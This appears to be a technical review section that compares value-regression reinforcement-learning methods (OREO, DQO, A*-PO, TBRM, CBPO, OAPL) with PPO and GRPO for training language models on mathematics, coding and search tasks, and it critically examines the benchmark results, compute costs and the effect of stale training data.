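### What the value network learns that the policy does not

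If training succeeded perfectly, the value network would be redundant afterward, because the soft Bellman equation would hold at every token and the change in value over a reasoning step would equal β times the policy's log ratio for that step. Wang and colleagues call the value network's estimate of this change explicit and the policy's estimate implicit. They compared the two on alternative next steps in two problems.

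In the GSM8K problem, the value network's estimate and the policy's log ratio both favoured the correct step. At one wrong step, where a character was calculated to have $80, the value network's estimate fell from 0.816 to 0.385, while the policy's log ratio implied a much smaller drop. In the harder MATH problem, only the value network's estimate favoured the correct step.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be the cause. The policy scores every possible next token from the same internal summary of the text so far, while the value network can process the new text before scoring it.

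The small size of the policy's figures is weaker evidence than it looks. OREO used β = 0.03, so to match the value network's drop of 0.431, the policy would have to make the wrong step about 1.7 million times less likely than the reference policy does. One or two passes over the data are unlikely to change the policy that much, and the KL penalty discourages so large a change. How the figures rank the steps matters more than their size, and two chosen examples can't show how often the policy and the value network rank steps differently.

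Ji and colleagues also show examples of the value changing after mistakes. In one, Gemma wrote an incorrect equation, and the value fell from 0.67 to 0.10. It then fell almost to zero, but rose to 0.47 after Gemma had reached the contradiction 0 = 6. All three of their examples came from the training set. The network had probably trained on these exact solutions and their outcomes, so the drops may partly reflect memorisation.

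#### Search guided by the value

Wang and colleagues' beam search results are stronger evidence that OREO's value network contains useful information. The search kept seven partial solutions at each step and generated seven continuations of each. Compared with greedy decoding, it raised accuracy by a relative 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. If the greedy scores were close to OREO's main results, these gains amount to about nine percentage points on each test.

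The search also used much more computation, generating 49 possible steps for each one that greedy decoding writes, and so up to 49 times as much text. A fairer baseline would be majority voting, which samples many complete solutions and picks the most common final answer, without a value network. For example, if a model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among 49 samples will almost always be correct. In their discussion of the results, Wang and colleagues compare the search only with greedy decoding, so it remains unknown whether the value network would beat voting with the same amount of computation.

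In ALFWorld, where the value network chose among sampled actions, the success rate rose quickly with the number of samples and levelled off at about five samples.

These results show that the value network is useful after training, but not that it improved the policy during training. A developer could train a value network separately on the same scored solutions and use it to guide a search with any policy. Wang and colleagues note that process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, learn from a similar objective. OREO's practical advantage is that it produces such a network without a separate training run.

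### Value networks in online training

PPO's value network is trained to predict something different, the average reward of the current policy, but it must also learn to judge partial solutions from final outcomes. Researchers have measured its accuracy much more carefully than that of the value networks in OREO and DQO.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) replaced PPO's value network with sampling. At each reasoning step, their method samples nine extra completions from the current policy and uses the fraction that are correct as the value. Everything else, including settings they had tuned for PPO, stays the same. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH.

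VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO in every case. It also beat GRPO, a variant of DPO, and repeated rejection sampling, none of which assigns credit within a response. The extra completions made each training iteration up to five times slower on the smaller model and twice as slow on the larger one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the total time PPO took on the smaller model and two-thirds on the larger one.

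To see why, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of partial solutions by sampling 256 completions of each. On MATH with the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of PPO's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose slowly to 65% during training, while the share for VinePPO's sampled values stayed between 70% and 90%. They also tested how well each method picked the best of five possible next steps. PPO's value network was close to chance for most of training, while VinePPO's sampling was highly accurate.

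A standard check had not revealed this weakness. PPO's value networks explained 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes, which would normally indicate good training. But most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success, so a network can score well by recognising which problems are easy, even if it can't compare two possible next steps, as credit assignment requires.

The predictions also became less accurate towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorises common openings and generalises poorly to the more varied text that follows. OREO's and DQO's networks may have the same weakness, which would be consistent with the worse results when λ is lowered and the good results of step-level OREO. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues report a comparable accuracy test.

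In VinePPO, credit assignment within a response helped, but the value network did it poorly. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with DVO, where values from tree search worked better than those from a frozen value network.

#### Repairing the network

A value network can do much better if trained carefully. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) modified PPO for long mathematical reasoning and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared its results with published results for GRPO and DAPO, an improved version of GRPO that also has no value network. The table gives mean accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem.

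| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| GRPO | 47% |
| DAPO | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33% |
| VAPO without length-adjusted λ | 45% |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54% |

Value pretraining made the largest difference. PPO's value network often starts as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished responses and gives misleading values to unfinished ones. Yue and colleagues therefore trained the value network on outcomes from a fixed policy for 50 steps before training the policy. Without this stage, accuracy reached only 11%, compared with the 50% that DAPO achieved with no value network.

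VAPO also uses separate λ settings for the two networks. The value network learns with λ = 1, so its targets are observed outcomes, as in DQO's best runs. The policy uses a lower λ that rises with the length of the response, from 0.98 at 1,000 tokens to 0.998 at 10,000, so its training makes some use of predicted values. Yue and colleagues don't report a run with λ = 1 for both networks, which would show whether those predictions help.

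VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO overstates the value network's contribution. VAPO also adds an imitation loss that directly raises the probability of correct solutions, and a method without a value network could use the same loss. Without it, VAPO scored 54%, a lead of four points, or roughly one more problem solved out of 30. VAPO matched DAPO's final score in 60% of the training steps, but that comparison leaves out the extra computation for training the value network.

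## How do value-regression methods compare with PPO and GRPO?

The papers that introduced DRO, DQO and OREO report no runs of PPO or GRPO, so they don't show whether a value network trained on fixed data can match online reinforcement learning. The main direct evidence comes from A\*-PO and TBRM, which have no separate value network and generate new responses as they train. In their developers' experiments, both roughly matched or slightly beat PPO and GRPO in mathematics. They also trained faster than PPO, but most of the time they saved over GRPO came from using fewer responses.

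### A\*-PO in mathematics

In May 2025, Brantley and colleagues compared A\*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL, which regresses on pairs of responses so that V\* cancels. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters without first doing supervised fine-tuning. On GSM8K, all four methods reached similar accuracy. A\*-PO used the least memory and stayed closest to the reference policy. Its training took about half as long as GRPO's and about as long as REBEL's.

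The MATH experiment used 7,500 training problems and four H100 GPUs. In the table, "Average" is the mean score on MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the AMC 2023 competition, and memory is the peak share of GPU memory in use. The hours for A\*-PO include the time spent estimating V\*.

| Model and method | MATH500 | Average | KL | Memory | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, PPO | 57.0% | 32.4% | 0.151 | 43% | 10.8 |
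| 1.5B, GRPO | 58.0% | 33.5% | 0.091 | 42% | 15.0 |
| 1.5B, REBEL | 57.8% | 33.2% | 0.098 | 63% | 10.3 |
| 1.5B, A\*-PO | 57.8% | 33.6% | 0.069 | 42% | 6.9 |
| 3B, PPO | 65.8% | 37.8% | 0.111 | 55% | 13.6 |
| 3B, GRPO | 66.0% | 38.6% | 0.102 | 50% | 18.3 |
| 3B, REBEL | 67.0% | 39.8% | 0.099 | 74% | 12.9 |
| 3B, A\*-PO | 66.2% | 38.9% | 0.082 | 49% | 8.8 |
| 7B, PPO | 74.4% | 48.7% | 0.133 | 93% | 20.5 |
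| 7B, GRPO | 73.2% | 49.1% | 0.172 | 78% | 20.2 |
| 7B, REBEL | 74.6% | 50.2% | 0.124 | 99% | 14.7 |
| 7B, A\*-PO | 76.2% | 50.3% | 0.078 | 77% | 11.0 |

A\*-PO's average was 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than PPO's at every model size. It was 1.2 points higher than GRPO's at 7B, but the two averages were nearly equal at the smaller sizes. These differences are small. On MATH500, for example, the 7B model trained with A\*-PO solved nine more problems out of 500 than the one trained with PPO.

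REBEL was just as accurate as A\*-PO. It beat A\*-PO on all four benchmarks at 3B, and their averages were within half a point of each other at the other two model sizes. Estimating V\* therefore did not clearly improve accuracy over cancelling it out with pairs of responses, as REBEL does. It did save memory, because A\*-PO could process one response at a time, whereas REBEL had to hold both responses of a pair in memory.

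#### The lower KL divergence

A\*-PO had the lowest KL divergence at every model size, perhaps partly because Brantley and colleagues gave it a penalty coefficient of 0.001, ten times the one they used for PPO and GRPO. PPO might also have stayed closer to the reference policy with a stronger penalty. They ran each method with only one setting, so the results don't show how each method's accuracy varies with KL divergence. At 7B, though, A\*-PO had both higher accuracy on MATH500 and lower KL divergence than PPO and GRPO.

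*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) lists the KL penalty among A\*-PO's limitations because it restricts how far the policy can move from the reference policy. The penalty may slow learning, but at β = 0.001 it barely limits the accuracy the policy could eventually reach, even on problems the reference policy very rarely solves.

#### Longer solutions

Brantley and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and already wrote long solutions. They trained it on 5,000 problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens per response. The table gives averages over two AIME and two HMMT competitions, with 120 problems in total. REBEL ran out of memory in this experiment.

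| Method | Avg@32 | Pass@32 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.21% | 42.50% | – |
| PPO | 21.52% | 55.00% | 88 |
| GRPO | 20.97% | 49.17% | 90 |
| A\*-PO | 21.57% | 50.83% | 49 |

PPO and A\*-PO had almost the same mean accuracy, but PPO solved 66 problems at least once, compared with 61 for A\*-PO, 59 for GRPO and 51 for the starting model. PPO's lead over A\*-PO came from three problems on AIME 2024 and two on HMMT 2025, so it is only weak evidence that PPO finds a wider range of solutions.

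### Where the time saving comes from

Brantley and colleagues trained every method on MATH for 25 passes over the problems. GRPO generated two responses per problem in each pass and made twice as many updates as A\*-PO. GRPO therefore trained on 50 responses per problem, while A\*-PO trained on 25 and sampled another eight beforehand to estimate V\*.

Dividing the total hours by the number of responses used for training removes nearly all of A\*-PO's time advantage over GRPO. A\*-PO took about 8% less time per response at 1.5B, 4% less at 3B and 9% more at 7B. GRPO used twice as many responses, so A\*-PO's time saving would largely disappear if GRPO could have reached the same accuracy in half as many passes.

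The group size of two probably made GRPO less efficient. GRPO learns from a pair only when one response is right and the other is wrong. This happens at most half the time, when the policy's success rate is 50%, and only 18% of the time when it is 90%. A pair also gives a poor estimate of the average reward, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that advantages can vary widely with a group of two. A\*-PO compared each response with a value based on eight samples, so it could usually learn from a single response.

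A larger group would make each GRPO pass slower but would waste fewer responses. With groups of eight, three passes would use 24 responses per problem, about as many as A\*-PO trained on. Brantley and colleagues did not report this comparison, so A\*-PO's twofold speed-up is only relative to GRPO with groups of two.

Another useful control would be an ordinary policy gradient that used A\*-PO's precomputed values as its baseline. Brantley and colleagues split each batch of 256 prompts in half and took one gradient step on each half. With so few steps per batch, A\*-PO's regression is close to a policy gradient with a KL penalty and a fixed baseline. Much of A\*-PO's efficiency may therefore come from reusing a good baseline, which doesn't require a regression loss.

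The time saving over PPO is more convincing because PPO, like A\*-PO, generated one response per problem in each pass. A\*-PO took 35% to 36% less time at the two smaller model sizes and 46% less at 7B, mainly because it had no value network to train. It also used 17% less memory than PPO at 7B. The memory saving of more than 30% reported in the abstract appears on MATH only against REBEL at the two smaller sizes.

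### TBRM with one response or four

Yuan and colleagues compared TBRM with GRPO more fairly by running TBRM with both one and four responses per prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,400 problems. Every run had 760 steps, with 128 prompts per step and responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows averages over AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

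| Method | Responses per prompt | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

One-response TBRM led PPO by 0.8 points at 1.5B and 1.0 at 7B, and four-response TBRM led GRPO by 0.8 points at 1.5B and 1.3 at 7B. TBRM didn't lead on every benchmark. On AIME 2024 at 7B, one-response TBRM scored 24.1% to PPO's 25.4%, although four-response TBRM scored 30.5% to GRPO's 28.9%. At 1.5B, GRPO scored higher than four-response TBRM on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.

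TBRM's small lead may come partly from better tuning. Yuan and colleagues mostly used the training software's recommended settings for PPO and GRPO, but TBRM's learning rate was 2 to 2.5 times PPO's. They also used a slightly different rate for one of the four TBRM runs, which suggests they tuned it to some extent. TBRM improved faster early in training, as one might expect with a higher learning rate. A search over learning rates for all three methods would show whether the lead persists.

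Yuan and colleagues also measured training time and memory use on the 7B model. With one response per prompt, TBRM took 22.5% less time per step than PPO and used a third less GPU memory. With four responses, its time and memory use were comparable to GRPO's. TBRM with one response was 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four, but its average accuracy was about 1.3 points lower. As with A\*-PO, the speed-up over GRPO came from generating fewer responses.

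Since TBRM trained on new responses at every step, these results don't test it as an offline method.

### Tests by other groups

TBRM kept its small lead over PPO in a later test by another group. In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B on 16,254 mathematics problems. Their baselines included PPO, DAPO (the improved version of GRPO) and GSPO (another GRPO variant). The methods used the same policy learning rate and the same generation and update budgets, so TBRM no longer had the higher learning rate.

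Their own method, CBPO, uses A\*-PO's formula to estimate V\* from the reference policy's responses, then fits the policy by the same kind of regression. One version, CBPO-OnPolicy, trains only on the latest responses, which makes it very similar to A\*-PO, but it uses one β throughout and takes 24 reference samples per prompt instead of eight. Each table cell gives Avg@32, then Pass@32, averaged over AIME 2025, Minerva Math, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

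| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 41.25 / 59.92 | 67.67 / 74.49 |
| DAPO | 41.37 / 61.98 | 66.65 / 73.65 |
| GSPO | 41.30 / 60.81 | 66.11 / 73.45 |
| CBPO-OnPolicy | 41.84 / 63.02 | 68.45 / 75.35 |
| TBRM | 42.31 / 64.11 | 69.23 / 75.70 |

TBRM's mean accuracy was 1.1 points higher than PPO's on the smaller model and 1.6 points higher on the larger one, similar to its leads in the original experiments. CBPO-OnPolicy led PPO by 0.6 and 0.8 points. Both methods also had higher Pass@32 than PPO, although PPO had beaten A\*-PO, a similar method, on that measure in the long-solution test.

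The reported variation between runs is too small to be credible. Cheng and colleagues averaged over five training seeds, and TBRM's scores on AIME 2025 had a standard deviation of only 0.05 points. With 30 problems and 32 attempts at each, a single correct response changes the score by 0.10 points, so the five runs would differ by only about one correct response out of 960. Repeated sampling from a single trained model should produce several times as much variation. The other methods have similarly small standard deviations, so these results deserve less weight than five seeds would normally justify.

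Compute use follows the same pattern as in the earlier experiments. On the 1.7B model, CBPO-Unified, a version of CBPO that combines all its data sources, took 119 GPU hours. TBRM, DAPO and GSPO were within 2% of that, while PPO took 233 hours because it also trained a value network. DRO-V, DQO and OREO would need similar extra compute during training, although they avoid generating new responses.

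#### The loss or the extra data

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether CBPO's regression is better than a standard two-stage pipeline, which fine-tunes on correct demonstrations and then runs DAPO. They gave one version of CBPO the same correct demonstrations and budget for new responses as the pipeline. On the 1.7B model, CBPO scored 42.37% on Avg@32 and 63.34% on Pass@32, while the pipeline scored 42.24% and 64.02%. The regression loss therefore made almost no difference when the two approaches used similar data.

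CBPO scored higher when it used data that the pipeline left out. Adding incorrect demonstrations, which supervised fine-tuning can't use directly, raised Avg@32 to 42.70%. Adding the reference policy's responses raised it to 43.08%.

Estimating V\* in CBPO can take a lot of compute. In an ablation of CBPO-Unified, mean accuracy rose from 42.4% to 45.3% as the number of reference samples increased from eight to 32. Because it trains partly on off-policy data, CBPO-Unified may need more samples than A\*-PO, whose accuracy levelled off at about eight.

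#### Arithmetic and chat

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compared TBRM with an online baseline, RLOO, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. RLOO is a close relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, which had only 0.5 billion parameters. TBRM solved 55% of puzzles in one attempt and RLOO solved 51%, but both solved 74% within 16 attempts.

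Plain TBRM's training loss oscillated without a clear downward trend. Li made training more stable by subtracting the average error of the other responses to the same prompt. This raised Pass@16 to 78% after 100 steps and 84% after 150. However, Pass@1 fell from 56% to 46% over the same 50 steps, so longer training helped the model solve more puzzles at least once in 16 tries but made it less likely to solve a puzzle on a single try.

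The subtraction also cancels V_θ(x) in one part of the loss, and Li gave that part 80% to 99% of the weight. The more stable version of TBRM therefore relied mostly on comparisons between responses, as REBEL does, and only slightly on the value.

There is less evidence on chat. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model and used another language model as the judge. CBPO-Unified had a win rate of 8.1% on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 7.5% for PPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with more than one turn, CBPO-Unified scored 6.91 and PPO scored 6.35. CBPO-Unified can reuse older responses, so these comparisons don't test the regression loss alone.

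### Regression on fixed data against PPO

Cheng and colleagues also tested a fully offline version, CBPO-Offline. It is the closest match here to training a policy and value function together offline, although it has no value network and instead uses a fixed estimate of V* for each prompt. They trained it on the reference policy's stored responses and on three solutions per problem from a larger model, two correct and one wrong. Each cell again shows Avg@32, then Pass@32.

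| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.03 / 53.92 | 61.87 / 67.74 |
| CBPO-Offline | 38.30 / 55.75 | 62.74 / 68.36 |
| PPO | 41.25 / 59.92 | 67.67 / 74.49 |
| CBPO-OnPolicy | 41.84 / 63.02 | 68.45 / 75.35 |

CBPO-Offline beat DPO by about one point in mean accuracy but trailed PPO by 3.0 points on the smaller model and 4.9 on the larger one. CBPO-OnPolicy, which used the same loss with fresh responses, scored 3.5 and 5.7 points higher than CBPO-Offline. CBPO-Offline's lower accuracy in this experiment therefore came mainly from the fixed dataset, not the regression loss. The two datasets also differed in who wrote the responses, because the offline one included solutions from the larger model.

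DQO's lead over DRO is weak evidence that a value network that scores partial solutions might close some of the gap. A direct test would train PPO and either DQO or OREO from the same starting model on the same problems.

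## How much is lost when the training data are old?

CBPO's offline and online versions differ in more than the age of their data, because a larger model generated part of the offline dataset. Cleaner experiments have the model being trained generate all the responses and vary only how often it generates new ones. In the best of these, never refreshing the data lost about half of the possible gain, while refreshing it every 100 updates caused no measurable loss in mathematics.

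### Changing only the refresh rate

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. One copy of the model generated responses and another received the gradient updates. The researchers copied the trained weights to the generating model after every update, after every 10 or 100 updates, or never. For comparison, they ran GRPO with fresh responses at every update. The table shows accuracy in mathematics, averaged over 50 attempts per problem.

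| Method and refresh rate | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

With fixed data, DPO achieved 44% to 56% of the improvement it achieved with fresh data. Refreshing the data every 100 updates recovered the rest. The refreshed runs differ too little to rank, especially because the reported standard errors cover repeated sampling from a trained model, not repeated training. Online DPO also matched GRPO, so much of the gap between offline DPO and online GRPO in other studies may come from the data rather than the loss.

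Old data did more harm in chat. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 53% with fixed data, 82% with a refresh every 10 updates and 83% with a refresh every update. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, the corresponding scores were 38.2, 43.0 and 50.4, so a lag of 10 updates did lower the score there. With a refresh every 5 updates, the score was 49.8. Lanchantin and colleagues found a refresh every 100 updates too unstable to use in chat. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, which the model got through in 32 updates, so it would have trained on the same responses about three times before each refresh.

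In some runs, the researchers changed more than the refresh rate. They also updated DPO's reference policy along with the generating model, which lets the policy move further from the original model over a full run. When they kept the reference policy fixed during online training in mathematics, responses were more likely to become very short and accuracy was more likely to fall. Some of the benefit of refreshing may therefore come from a looser penalty on moving away from the original model.

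OREO can also learn from new data. Wang and colleagues ran three rounds on 1.5-billion-parameter models, using the latest policy to generate a new dataset for each round. OREO's accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rose in every round and stayed ahead of the baselines, which also improved. Rejection sampling had nearly stopped improving by the third round. Wang and colleagues suggest that OREO keeps learning because each new policy makes new kinds of mistakes, which rejection sampling discards. But each round added training as well as new data, and the paper doesn't describe a control trained for the same number of updates on the first dataset. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much OREO loses by training on old data.

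### OAPL with a lagging generator

OAPL trains by regression on responses from a lagged copy of the policy, without importance weights. In February 2026, Ritter and colleagues compared it with GRPO on competition mathematics, starting from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. OAPL updated the model that generated its responses every 50 training iterations. GRPO's data were at most one iteration old, and it used importance sampling to correct for differences between the generation and training software. Both methods sampled eight responses per prompt, and neither penalised departure from the original model.

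Over three runs of each method, OAPL had higher average accuracy than GRPO on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025, as measured by Pass@1, Pass@5 and Pass@10. Ritter and colleagues used each run's highest accuracy on the test problems, which overstates the accuracy of both methods. It should overstate GRPO's more, because GRPO's runs were noisier.

The policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, collapsed during GRPO training but not during OAPL training. With up to 256 attempts per problem, OAPL stayed ahead of GRPO on average and on every benchmark except BRUMO, where both methods had passed 90% by 64 attempts. Both beat the starting model across the whole range. Chaudhry's GRPO experiment, by contrast, found no gain over its starting model at 64 attempts.

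OAPL did better than GRPO despite using older data, so in this setting the choice of method mattered more than a lag of 50 iterations. Tuning may have helped, since the researchers tried four combinations of OAPL's two β values and report no similar search for GRPO. OAPL also learned steadily with a refresh every 100 iterations. A run with a refresh at every iteration would show how much the lag hurts OAPL's performance, but the researchers don't report one.

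#### Matching DeepCoder

The lag was longer in programming. Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, a public model that its developers had trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with a modified GRPO. They started from the same model and used two rounds of OAPL:

1. The starting model wrote eight responses to every prompt in DeepCoder's training set. After removing prompts with no correct response, the researchers trained on the rest once, which took about 400 updates.
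2. The resulting model wrote new responses to 4,000 of the prompts, and the researchers trained on these for four passes.

On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the OAPL model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder at every number of attempts tested. OAPL used about 200,000 training responses, while DeepCoder used about 650,000. DeepCoder's early responses had a shorter length limit. If each of those counts as half a response, DeepCoder's total falls to about 580,000, still almost three times OAPL's.

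Two details weaken the evidence that OAPL matches DeepCoder's accuracy. The researchers used LiveCodeBench scores to choose the best of four second-round checkpoints. They also couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so they compared OAPL with their own lower measurement. OAPL used so many fewer responses that small changes in either score wouldn't erase its advantage. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because OAPL also reused its second dataset four times. A version of GRPO that reused its data might also have needed fewer responses.

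A lag of 400 updates is very different from never refreshing the data, because after those updates the improved model wrote new responses, including successes and mistakes that the original model would rarely have produced. DRO-V's smaller model was trained for up to 40,000 updates on one dataset. OAPL's data were even fresher in the mathematics experiment, where the lagged model kept writing new responses throughout training. OAPL's results therefore support infrequent refreshing, but provide little evidence about how DRO-V, DQO or OREO would do on a dataset that never changes.

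### GRPO can also use old data

Methods other than value regression can also tolerate old data. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained with GRPO and generated new data every 1,024 updates, instead of the usual four or so. A full run of 4,096 updates therefore needed only four rounds of generation.

Standard GRPO did badly under these conditions. Its clipping usually takes effect once a token's probability has changed by more than 20%. As the policy moved away from the old data, clipping removed more and more of the updates, and accuracy levelled off early. When the probability was allowed to rise up to fivefold or fall without limit, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed.

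Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to failed responses. Repeated updates can make a token in a failed response thousands of times less likely than when the old policy generated it. The current policy would then almost never reach the text that follows, but GRPO keeps training on that text because it weights each token by the change in that token's own probability and ignores the changes for earlier tokens. Removing the text after the first very unlikely token prevented the collapse, but removing only the very unlikely tokens did not.

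The modified method, μ-GRPO, uses the looser clipping and drops an entire failed response if the probability of any token in it falls below one ten-thousandth of the token's original probability. It matched or beat standard GRPO's average accuracy on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average. The method still used each response for one update, so the time saving came from generating in large batches and switching less often between generation and training.

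Ritter and colleagues did not test a GRPO baseline like this one, so OAPL's advantage over GRPO may be smaller when both methods are adapted to old data.

### Why OAPL works without importance weights

In principle, OAPL doesn't need importance weights because the optimal policy fits every response exactly, however many correct and wrong responses the data contain.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) generalise this point in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, from October 2026. They ask when a policy-gradient update on old data leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as any sound method should. For a broad class of updates, they prove that there are only two ways:

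- **Importance weights for whole responses.** Their variance typically grows exponentially with the length of the response.
- **A KL penalty and the right baseline.** At the optimal policy, the baseline must equal V*. The average of the reward minus β times the log ratio, taken over stored responses to the same prompt, meets this condition.

The second option explains why DRO's variance loss and TBRM can work on old data. Cao and colleagues show that this baseline gives the same update as the variance loss, and that TBRM's loss leads to the same policy if the network can adjust each prompt's value freely. The proof assumes deterministic transitions, so it doesn't cover agents in environments with random outcomes.

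#### The two values of β

OAPL departs from this theory in practice, because Ritter and colleagues used β = 1 to estimate the value and β = 0.001 in the penalty. If two of eight responses are correct, the estimated value is 0.36 with β = 1, far below the optimal value of 0.999 for the β in the penalty. No policy can then fit all the targets, so training optimizes for something other than π*. A*-PO also uses a larger β for the value than for the penalty.

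Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) work out what that is in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*. Write ρ(y) for the response's new probability divided by its old one, and A(y) for its advantage, which is the reward minus the estimated value. The policy that training aims for satisfies

ln ρ(y) + c · ρ(y) = A(y)/β

where β is the one in the penalty and c is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Its sign depends on the estimated value:

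- If the value is exactly right, c is zero and the target is the usual optimal policy.
- If the value is too low, c is positive. The probability of a high-reward response then rises much less steeply with its advantage, which Sakhi and colleagues call pessimism.
- If the value is too high, c is negative. The target is then more extreme than the exponential formula, and small errors in the advantage can change it sharply.

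In the 25% example with β = 0.5, using the mean reward as the value makes c about 0.26, which accounts for the drop in the success rate from 71% to 60%. The drop is a loss if the aim is to reach π* exactly. But using the mean reward can be a useful precaution when there are only a few old responses per prompt, because the policy is less likely to concentrate on those that happened to score well.

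Using the same small β for both purposes has the opposite effect. Each response is included in the group used to estimate its value, so correct responses are compared with a higher value than wrong ones. With groups of eight in this example, the average value is 0.56 for correct responses and 0.40 for wrong ones. Sakhi and colleagues prove that this overlap makes c negative on average, even though the estimate is correctly normalised within every group. Using a larger β for the value brings the estimate closer to the mean reward and can make c positive again. The proof applies more closely to OAPL than to A\*-PO, which estimates values from one set of responses and trains on new ones.

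A second reason for the larger β may be the size of the updates. With β = 0.001 for both purposes and two correct responses out of eight, each correct response has an advantage of only 0.001 and each wrong one has −0.999. At first, training would do almost nothing except make wrong responses less likely, and repeatedly suppressing failed responses led to collapse in the GRPO experiments by Tian and colleagues. With β = 1 for the value, the advantages are 0.64 and −0.36. When answers are simply right or wrong, the size of the updates may matter more than the target policy, because the penalty is so weak that either target would solve the problem almost every time.

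#### A simpler choice of value

Sakhi and colleagues propose replacing the estimated V* with the group's mean reward minus β. This guarantees that c is at least 1 and requires only one β. They compared this method with OAPL on Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems and groups of four responses. With a lag of 32 updates, their method remained stable at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL's entropy and accuracy fell at the smaller values. At lags of 128 and 256 updates, OAPL became unstable, and their method reached higher accuracy than OAPL.

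However, their version of OAPL used a single β, unlike the version that Ritter and colleagues found to work. The experiment supports the explanation for using two values of β but doesn't show that the new method beats OAPL as its developers run it.

The new method also makes it less clear how much V* contributes to these results. At β = 0.001, its value is the mean reward minus 0.001, which is practically GRPO's baseline. OAPL's value of 0.36 is also much closer to the mean reward, 0.25, than to 0.999. The regression form and its penalty for leaving the old policy may therefore matter more than an accurate estimate of V*.

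Cao and colleagues give a more general argument for a lower baseline. Lowering it by a constant is equivalent to adding some supervised training on all the stored responses, which keeps the policy close to the data. The trained policy is then guaranteed to perform comparably to any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others poorly. Otherwise, the guarantee requires data that cover every policy the method might choose. But in their theory the reduction shrinks as the dataset grows, so it doesn't directly justify a change as large as OAPL's from 0.999 to 0.36. The paper doesn't test how large the reduction should be for a language model.

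### Larger models

#### Search agents in a few rounds

*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that Databricks researchers trained with OAPL. The agent answers questions by repeatedly searching a fixed collection of documents. It started as GLM 4.5 Air, a large open-weight model that uses only part of its network for each token. Training took at most three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote practice questions and attempted each one eight times. The researchers discarded questions that it always or never answered correctly, then trained it on the rest using OAPL's loss with two values of β.

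After two rounds, the agent's scores rose on both tasks it trained on, from 44.7 to 58.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires a single hard-to-find answer, and from 66.0 to 80.2 on TREC-Biogen, which requires biomedical reports. Its average on four other search tasks rose from 51.2 to 53.7.

A version trained only on TREC-Biogen shows the benefit of refreshing the data. Its score rose in each of three rounds, from 66.0 to 85.0. *KARL* reports that the first round alone took it past Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 75.2, so one fixed dataset supplied at least nine of the 19 points and later datasets supplied the rest. After three rounds, its better answer from two attempts beat the original model's best from sixteen. However, the test has only 65 questions, and the researchers used some of them as examples when generating the training questions. They removed exact and near duplicates, but the training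 questions may still have resembled the test unusually closely.

The agent's long attempts required a change to the method. When an attempt outgrew the model's context, the model summarised its progress and continued from the summary. The researchers trained on each segment separately, using the final reward of the whole attempt and the value estimated at the original question. If an attempt has five segments, the targets for its log ratios add up to five times what the original identity requires. Training on segments separately reduces memory use, but it weakens the penalty on long attempts and doesn't distinguish useful segments from useless ones.

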